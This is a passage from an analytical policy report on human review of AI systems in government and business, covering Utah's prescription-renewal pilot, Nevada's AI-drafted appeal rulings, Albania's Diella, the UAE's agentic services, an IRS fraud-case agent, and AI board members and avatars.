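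Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to a 2019 Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submissions generally favoured the same procedures for challenging algorithmic decisions as for challenging human ones. That seems right for an individual error, but Robodebt showed that ordinary appeals can leave a bad rule in force for everyone else. Most of the submissions came from universities and companies, so they are weak evidence of what claimants want.

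All this research is about preferences and perceptions, so it cannot show which procedure corrects the most errors. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers cases with known answers and varying the procedure. For example, half the reviewers could speak to the claimant while the other half saw only the file.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing how quickly human review can be relaxed. In January 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. The system may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can act alone. Reviewers will then check a random sample of about 10% of renewals.

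Finding 250 good renewals in a row rules out frequent errors but not rare ones. If the system wrongly renewed one prescription in 500, there would be a 61% chance that the first 250 contained no errors. Once sampling began, the sample would miss nine out of ten patients with a wrong renewal. That may be acceptable for a drug whose misuse causes a rash, but a drug with dangerous interactions needs a larger sample or continued approval of every case.

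In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that nobody had consulted it. It warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years. Checking the AI system's accuracy does not fully answer this objection, because a renewal can satisfy every rule even when the patient needs a different drug.

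The state's licensing division and AI office published *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) in reply to the letter, which 11 of the board's 14 members had signed. News From The States reported that they declined to suspend the pilot because a practitioner was still approving every renewal. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The reply defends the first stage well, but not the later ones, when most renewals are issued without anyone approving them first. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

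Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI's recommendations generally agreed with physicians' judgment in the pilot's first five months. But the sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has begun an independent review. Agreement is also hard to interpret when physicians see the recommendation first, because they may have reached the same conclusion themselves or deferred to the AI. Asking some physicians to decide before they see the recommendation would distinguish these explanations.

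As a stage between approving each renewal in advance and checking only a sample, a physician could review every renewal soon after the system issues it. This would still cover every patient and might catch errors in time to change the treatment. But reaching a set number of renewals is a poor reason to relax oversight unless the earlier reviews also found few errors.

### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

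In Nevada, a worker who disagrees with a decision about unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. The state's employment department bought a system from Google that reads the transcript and documents, looks up the law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must then approve. The worker now gets a human check of an AI draft instead of a human judgment.

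Early accounts of the system were misleading. In May 2025, Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) described it as already in use. The department's technology chief said the system took two minutes to draft a decision and a referee needed three to five minutes to check it. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, claimed decisions were up to 75% faster but gave no error rate.

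In March 2026, however, the department was still testing the system on old appeals and planned to introduce it within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The earlier speed figures therefore probably came from tests. The system had sometimes cited the wrong law and had missed information in some documents, but the department's director said the department had fixed these faults. The department now expected a referee's review to take 10 to 30 minutes. It does not need claimants' consent to use the system.

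The contract required the AI system to produce decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. At exactly that rate, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught 80 of them, 20 people or employers would receive a wrong ruling. If referees caught only 30, 70 would. The benefit to claimants depends heavily on how well referees check the drafts. A full comparison would also need the error rate of rulings that referees write themselves.

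*Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Nevada Current, 2026) reports that the department was using the AI system by September, but that nobody had reviewed its failures or looked for automation bias. Legislators had heard of people who asked to speak to a person during an appeal and could not, though these reports do not establish that the AI system was responsible. State senator Dina Neal wants an audit, and a legislative committee has approved a request for a bill on AI oversight for the session beginning in February 2027.

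Unlike many reviewers, a Nevada referee has attended the hearing, so she may well notice if a draft ignores a witness. Critics doubt that she will have time to do more. The headline of Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes the objection that the savings come only "if the review is very cursory". Bryan Driscoll argues in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck.

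Driscoll treats automation bias as practically certain, a stronger claim than the Dutch experiments justify, but his argument about time pressure doesn't depend on this. A hearing can last five hours, and even a sceptical referee cannot reread the transcript in 30 minutes, so she has to trust either her memory or the draft.

### What a reviewer needs

In the earlier example, a claimant's Universal Credit fell because of a duplicated earnings record. A reviewer who reads only the letter will find a clear reason and correct arithmetic. To find the mistake, she needs access to the earnings records as well as the machine's summary, and she has to notice that two entries describe the same wages.

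The same problem arises in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether prescription renewals should depend on access to the patient's health record. If a patient forgets to mention an abnormal kidney test and neither the AI system nor the physician can see it, the physician's approval doesn't protect against the omission. Doctors may also renew prescriptions without a full record, so the fair comparison is with ordinary practice. But in either setting, a second reviewer with the same incomplete information is a weak check.

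Access is of little use to reviewers who lack time. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports Green's observation that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. An agency should set the time for a review according to how long staff take to find planted errors. If it bases the time on the savings it promised when it bought the software, it in effect decides in advance how often reviewers will agree with the software.

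The reviewer also needs the power to change the result, in practice as well as in law. Australian assessors who cannot override the tool that sets older people's home support may notice a mistake but cannot correct it. A Nevada referee has the legal authority, but a manager who counted only completed cases could still discourage her from using it. Agencies should require reasons when a reviewer overrules the machine, so that someone can detect a pattern like the one in Kentucky's courts. They should also check a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, because otherwise agreeing becomes easier than overruling it.

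Finally, the reviewer should be independent of the first decision. Someone who approved a refusal has a reason to defend it on appeal, and a company's own physicians have a reason to find that its product works. The reviewer should also be independent of the software, because a model that recommended a refusal and later drafts the appeal ruling may misread the same document twice. A reviewer who reaches her own view before reading the draft is less likely to repeat the model's mistake, although this gives up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

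At 20 minutes each, 10,000 claims would take about 3,300 hours for a person to review, roughly two people's work for a year. If the software refused 1,500 of those claims, reviewing only the refusals would take 500 hours and cover the people most likely to lose money they need. The agency would still have to check a sample of the approvals, since a claimant who is overpaid may later be told to repay the money.

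## AI ministers, board members and agents in use

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his government as a minister. Since then the United Arab Emirates has promised to move half of its government services to AI agents, and the US tax agency has begun testing an agent on suspected fraud cases. The officials promoting these systems do not always distinguish what a system does now from what they hope it will do.

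### Diella's first year as a minister

Rama put Diella in charge of all public procurement, the contracts that public bodies award to private companies. Tirana Times (2025) reported his promise that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption" because nobody could bribe or intimidate an AI system. According to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), the system would assess each bid independently, which would mean that Diella decided who won the contracts.

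Diella's known activities are much more modest. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the country's public services portal. A week after the announcement, its avatar addressed parliament from a large screen. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February that Diella was technically still a chatbot. IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Diella won an innovation award in Dubai that month, from more than 1,500 entries.

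In June 2026, nine months after Rama's announcement, an official from Albania's Public Procurement Agency was still describing AI bid evaluation as a plan. According to European Movement in Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026), the government expects AI to help estimate contract values, draft specifications, evaluate bids and handle complaints. These uses would be part of a new electronic procurement system, for which officials had approved the terms of reference.

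IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the government had promised Diella's decisions would be auditable, but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. In November the government used the avatar in a video message to present a reform that centralises procurement, according to JavaNews.al's *“Më pak burokraci”- Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri* (2026). The public record therefore supports calling Diella a chatbot and a spokesperson, but contains no tender that Diella is known to have decided.

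The actor Anila Bisha has sued the Council of Ministers, the agency that runs Diella, the private company that helped produce the avatar, and Rama over the use of her likeness. She says she agreed in December 2024 to let the government use her image and voice for the e-Albania chatbot for one year, and that nobody told her the avatar would become a minister. She is seeking €1 million in damages. The government denies misusing her likeness.

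### The investigation of the agency that built it

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which manages the state's databases and IT systems, developed Diella, Albania's AI minister. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered measures against senior AKSHI officials, and Tirana Times reported that the director and her deputy were under house arrest. According to IntelliNews's summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, prosecutors accuse officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. By mid-August prosecutors had not indicted anyone, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

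These accusations matter because AKSHI also led the working group that wrote the terms of reference for the new procurement system, though they are not evidence that Diella itself is faulty. Whoever controls a system's criteria, data and updates can use them to favour a company. For example, an official could require five years' experience with a particular database that only one bidder has used. The software would then apply the requirement to every bid, and the favoured company would win.

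Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and that his kidnappers threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Rama's case for Diella was that nobody can threaten a machine, but an incorruptible evaluator would do nothing to protect the people at the companies that bid and complain.

### Why the Constitutional Court left the decrees in force

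Diella's title rests on two presidential decrees of September 2025 that appointed Rama and his cabinet, but they did not appoint Diella the same way as the other ministers. *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, by Kayser-Bril, quotes the wording that Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Kayser-Bril concluded after two weeks that Diella was not really part of the government.

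Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul these provisions. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in statute. The court announced on 8 October 2026 that it had rejected the request, and Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints the announcement. The court begins with a principle that seems to favour the MPs, which is that the use of AI cannot alter the constitutional and legal rules on public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers.

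A majority of the judges nevertheless rejected the request because it fit none of the three kinds of case the court considered. The court can review general rules, but it held that the disputed wording affected only Rama and itself created no powers or structures. It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the MPs were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one, so they lacked standing. It can also examine whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found no actual office-holder.

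The full reasoning followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program with no legal capacity and no rights of its own, so the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. The court also said Diella is not a ministry, because it has no organisation, property or legal liability, and called it a tool for processing data in procurement. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

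In effect, the majority left the decrees in force because they had changed so little. This helps accountability, since no official can now plausibly argue that Diella made a decision and nobody else has to answer for it. The dissenters also have a point, because the government can still call a data-processing tool a minister, and citizens who see it address parliament may reasonably think it holds an office. The MPs still have no ruling on whether a president may put such a title in a decree.

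The court's description of Diella as a procurement tool goes further than the procurement agency's June account. The judges decided the case on written documents, and their reasoning would be the same even if the system had never processed a bid. The ruling is therefore good authority on Diella's legal status but weak evidence of what the system does.

### What a losing bidder can contest

A company that loses a tender in Albania can complain to the procurement appeals commission and then go to an ordinary court, without needing the Constitutional Court. The commission received 1,151 complaints in 2024, up from 1,019 the year before, according to Euronews Albania's *EU Report*. It issued 1,050 decisions, of which 42, or 4%, went on to court. If the constitutional principle holds, the public body that awards a contract remains responsible for the award whatever software it used, and it cannot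 answer a complaint by attributing the decision to Diella.

How much this helps depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a company offers to repair a road for €900,000 but loses to a rival that asked for €1 million, because the software wrongly recorded the company's insurance certificate as expired. The company can show the commission the date on the certificate and ask it to annul the award, without knowing anything about the software. If the commission also uses AI to handle complaints, as the government plans, a person there would still have to read the certificate itself.

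If the software gave the company's technical proposal 61 points out of 100, when the minimum was 65, the company could not identify an error without the scoring criteria, the rival's marks and the passages on which the software based its assessment. Albanian law does not clearly entitle it to all of these. Parliament passed amendments authorising AI in procurement in 2024, well before Diella's promotion, but they do not specify the type of technology, the method or which institution is responsible for what. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, concludes that the amendments fail to clarify accountability. The Constitutional Court's principle rules out the machine as the responsible party, but it does not determine what evidence the responsible party must disclose.

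Brojka warned at the June meeting that a system trained on past tenders could learn to favour companies that won before, including those that won improperly. A losing company sees only its own file, so an auditor would have to compare many awards to detect the pattern. Brojka also pointed out that Albania's historical procurement data are incomplete and only partly digitised, and that its institutions have limited capacity to audit algorithms.

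### The Emirates' plan for agentic government

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet announced that agentic AI would take over half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said AI could now manage operations and run a series of actions "without human intervention". He also said the government would assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they adopted AI.

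In May the cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. It also put each agency's minister or head in charge of the team carrying out the change there, and launched a programme to train 80,000 employees. This makes it fairly clear who is responsible for introducing the agents, but less clear who would answer for an agent's decision in a particular case.

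By August the emphasis had changed. *Human-centric AI*, an article in the Indian magazine *The Week*, describes a model in which agents carry out and coordinate work while officials set priorities and exercise "judgment over consequential matters". It quotes no law or official to support this assurance, so it is weaker evidence of policy than the cabinet's announcements.

The two descriptions are compatible if agents decide routine matters and people decide important ones, but then much depends on who decides which matters are routine. A ministry might treat the renewal of shop licences as routine because it approves nearly all of them. But if an agent confused two companies with similar names and refused a renewal, the shopkeeper could not legally open, so the decision would be important to her. Having an official read every refusal would solve most of this problem, but it would slow the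 service down, and a minister whose assessment depends on the speed of adoption has a reason not to require it.

Neither cabinet announcement mentions how a person could appeal against an agent's decision. Existing complaint procedures and courts may still be available, but the shopkeeper would need to know that an agent had refused her, what records it had used and which official could reverse the refusal. The cabinet approved drafting a federal law on AI in health care that would cover legal liability and patients' rights, which is the nearest thing to a specific safeguard. The announcements include no equivalent for taxes or licences.

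The progress figures are also limited. The Week reports that more than 50 federal bodies have taken part in workshops and that the government has launched its first agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. These figures cover preparation but not how many cases the agents have completed, how many applications they have refused or how often they were wrong.

Even the 50% target is hard to interpret. Suppose a ministry offers 20 services, and the ten least used receive 2% of all applications. Converting those ten would meet a target that counts services, but 98% of applications would be handled as before. Converting only the busiest service could affect far more people but would count as just 5%. A report in April 2028 that the government had reached its target would mean little unless it also gave the number of cases handled by the converted services.

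Early results from the Emirates could still be useful. If an agent wrongly closed even one shop, that would show that the safeguards can fail, and an investigation could find out why. But ministries will probably start with their simplest services, so a low error rate there would not reliably predict the error rate in tax audits, where the facts are often disputed. Tax auditing is already among the first areas to get an agent, and that agent's error rate would be more informative than an average across all agents.

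### A tax agent that builds the case

In the pilot at the IRS, the US tax agency, the agent has a narrower job. Jim Clifford, who directs the IRS's work on the integrity of tax returns, described it on 13 November 2026 at a conference and in an interview for *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026). Machine-learning models already pick out unusual returns, which the IRS compares with other data to judge the risk of fraud or identity theft. The agent would then organise the correspondence with the taxpayer, read and summarise the pages she sends in, "build a case" and pass it to an employee for a decision.

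Clifford insisted that people would still make the judgments. He gave no date for introducing the agent, but he expects the IRS to extend it to other areas if the tests succeed. He also said the IRS is "99% accurate" in stopping attempted identity theft refund fraud. That figure concerns existing fraud controls, not the agent. It also doesn't show how many honest people have their refunds held up, which matters because an agency could stop all such fraud by holding every refund.

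An employee who makes the final decision may know only what the agent put in the file. A Contestability research note by Kerry Thornhill, *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), gives a hypothetical example. The IRS holds a woman's return for an identity check. She replies that she moved in March and encloses her lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent's summary reads "address documents provided". An employee with a queue of cases reads the summary and keeps the hold in place. The notice she receives states only that her reply did not resolve the concern.

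She cannot know whether the IRS employee saw the employer's letter, even if it would have settled the matter. Bracken's report leaves open whether employees will get the original pages along with the summary, and whether the IRS will keep the summary. To find out what went wrong, she or someone acting for her would need several records.

| Record | What it would establish in her case |
|---|---|
| Every page she sent, with the date it arrived | That the IRS had the employer's letter |
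| The summary exactly as the employee received it | Whether it mentioned the letter |
| A log of the pages the agent opened and the data it compared them with | Whether the agent read the letter, and what seemed to contradict it |
| The version of the agent and its instructions | Whether an auditor could repeat the process and get the same omission |
| The pages the employee opened before deciding | Whether any person saw the letter |
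| The employee's reasons | Which point she has to rebut |

The IRS could reasonably object to giving her everything on this list, because some people who reply to these letters are fraudsters and could use a full log to learn which checks to prepare for. But that objection applies mainly to the comparison data and the agent's instructions, which the IRS could show to an appeals officer or a judge instead. It could safely give her back her own pages, along with the summary of them and the reasons for the decision.

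In September the IRS's inspector general examined the documentation for five AI uses and found that four had no record of testing (Bracken, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, 2026). Managers said they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use as of November. It has hundreds of uses for AI and had not assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, 2026). This record gives some cause for concern, but the inspector general's finding is only indirect evidence of how well the IRS would document an agent's work, because it is based on records of testing rather than individual case files.

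Staffing will affect how carefully employees check the summaries. The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and has since hired more than 4,000 people, but the total has hardly changed (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). An agent that reads every page could do better than an exhausted employee who skims, and its log would be more reliable than the employee's memory. The danger, as with the referees in Nevada, is that employees will have too little time to open the documents.

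Because the agent is still in a pilot, the IRS can measure omissions before they affect anyone. It could prepare several hundred replies in which one page resolves the case, vary where that page appears, and count how often the agent's summary mentions it. It could then give the same replies to employees, half with the summary and half with only the original pages, and compare their decisions. This would show whether the agent leads employees to miss evidence they would otherwise have found, which can't be learned from the pilot's speed.

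### AI systems on company boards

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI had become a voting member of its board of directors. The fund controls much of the country's oil, uranium and railway industry. In 2024 Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company had made an AI system a board observer without a vote.

Samruk-Kazyna's announcement is evidence that the fund wanted SKAI to have a vote, but not that the vote has legal effect. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies has long reserved board seats for natural persons. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has the same rule, and every British company must have at least one director who is a natural person. Minutes recording how SKAI voted and whether its vote ever changed a result would be much better evidence of its influence than its board title.

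The law requires directors to be human because they control other people's money and must answer for losing it. In Britain, for example, directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, and the company can sue them if their carelessness causes a loss. An AI system can analyse a proposal, perhaps better than some directors, but the company could not recover any money from the system.

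Suppose eight directors and an AI system vote on whether to buy a mine. The directors split four to four, the system votes in favour, and the purchase loses $50 million. The company could sue the four directors who voted in favour if they had been careless, and the system's agreement would be a poor defence. But the purchase passed only because of the system's vote, for which nobody owed a director's duties, although whoever gave the system that vote bears some responsibility for the result.

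Making the system an adviser would avoid this problem. The board would get the same analysis, but the tie would remain unless a director changed her mind, and she would be responsible for her own vote. She would still need to understand the analysis well enough to defend it. If the board always followed the system's advice, the system would control the board's decisions even without a vote, and keeping the seat for a human would give shareholders little real protection.

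### Chief executives' avatars

Some chief executives have used AI likenesses of themselves to speak for their companies. In May 2025, avatars of Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the Swedish payments company Klarna, and Eric Yuan, who runs the video-call company Zoom, presented parts of their companies' quarterly results. Both executives disclosed this. An avatar that reads an approved script raises few new questions of accountability, because it is much like a recorded speech. If the script misstated the company's profits, investors could hold the company responsible, along with any executive who approved the figure.

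An avatar that answers questions live is a harder case, because the executive may not know what it has said. Suppose an employee asks her chief executive's avatar whether her office will close, and it assures her that it won't. She turns down another job, and the office closes two months later. Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's advice about fares, and an employer that invited its staff to consult the avatar would have trouble disowning the assurance. Whether the employee could recover her loss would depend on employment law and on how reasonable it was to rely on the answer. The executive's familiar face and voice might make that reliance seem more reasonable. She would also need a transcript, which probably only the company would have.
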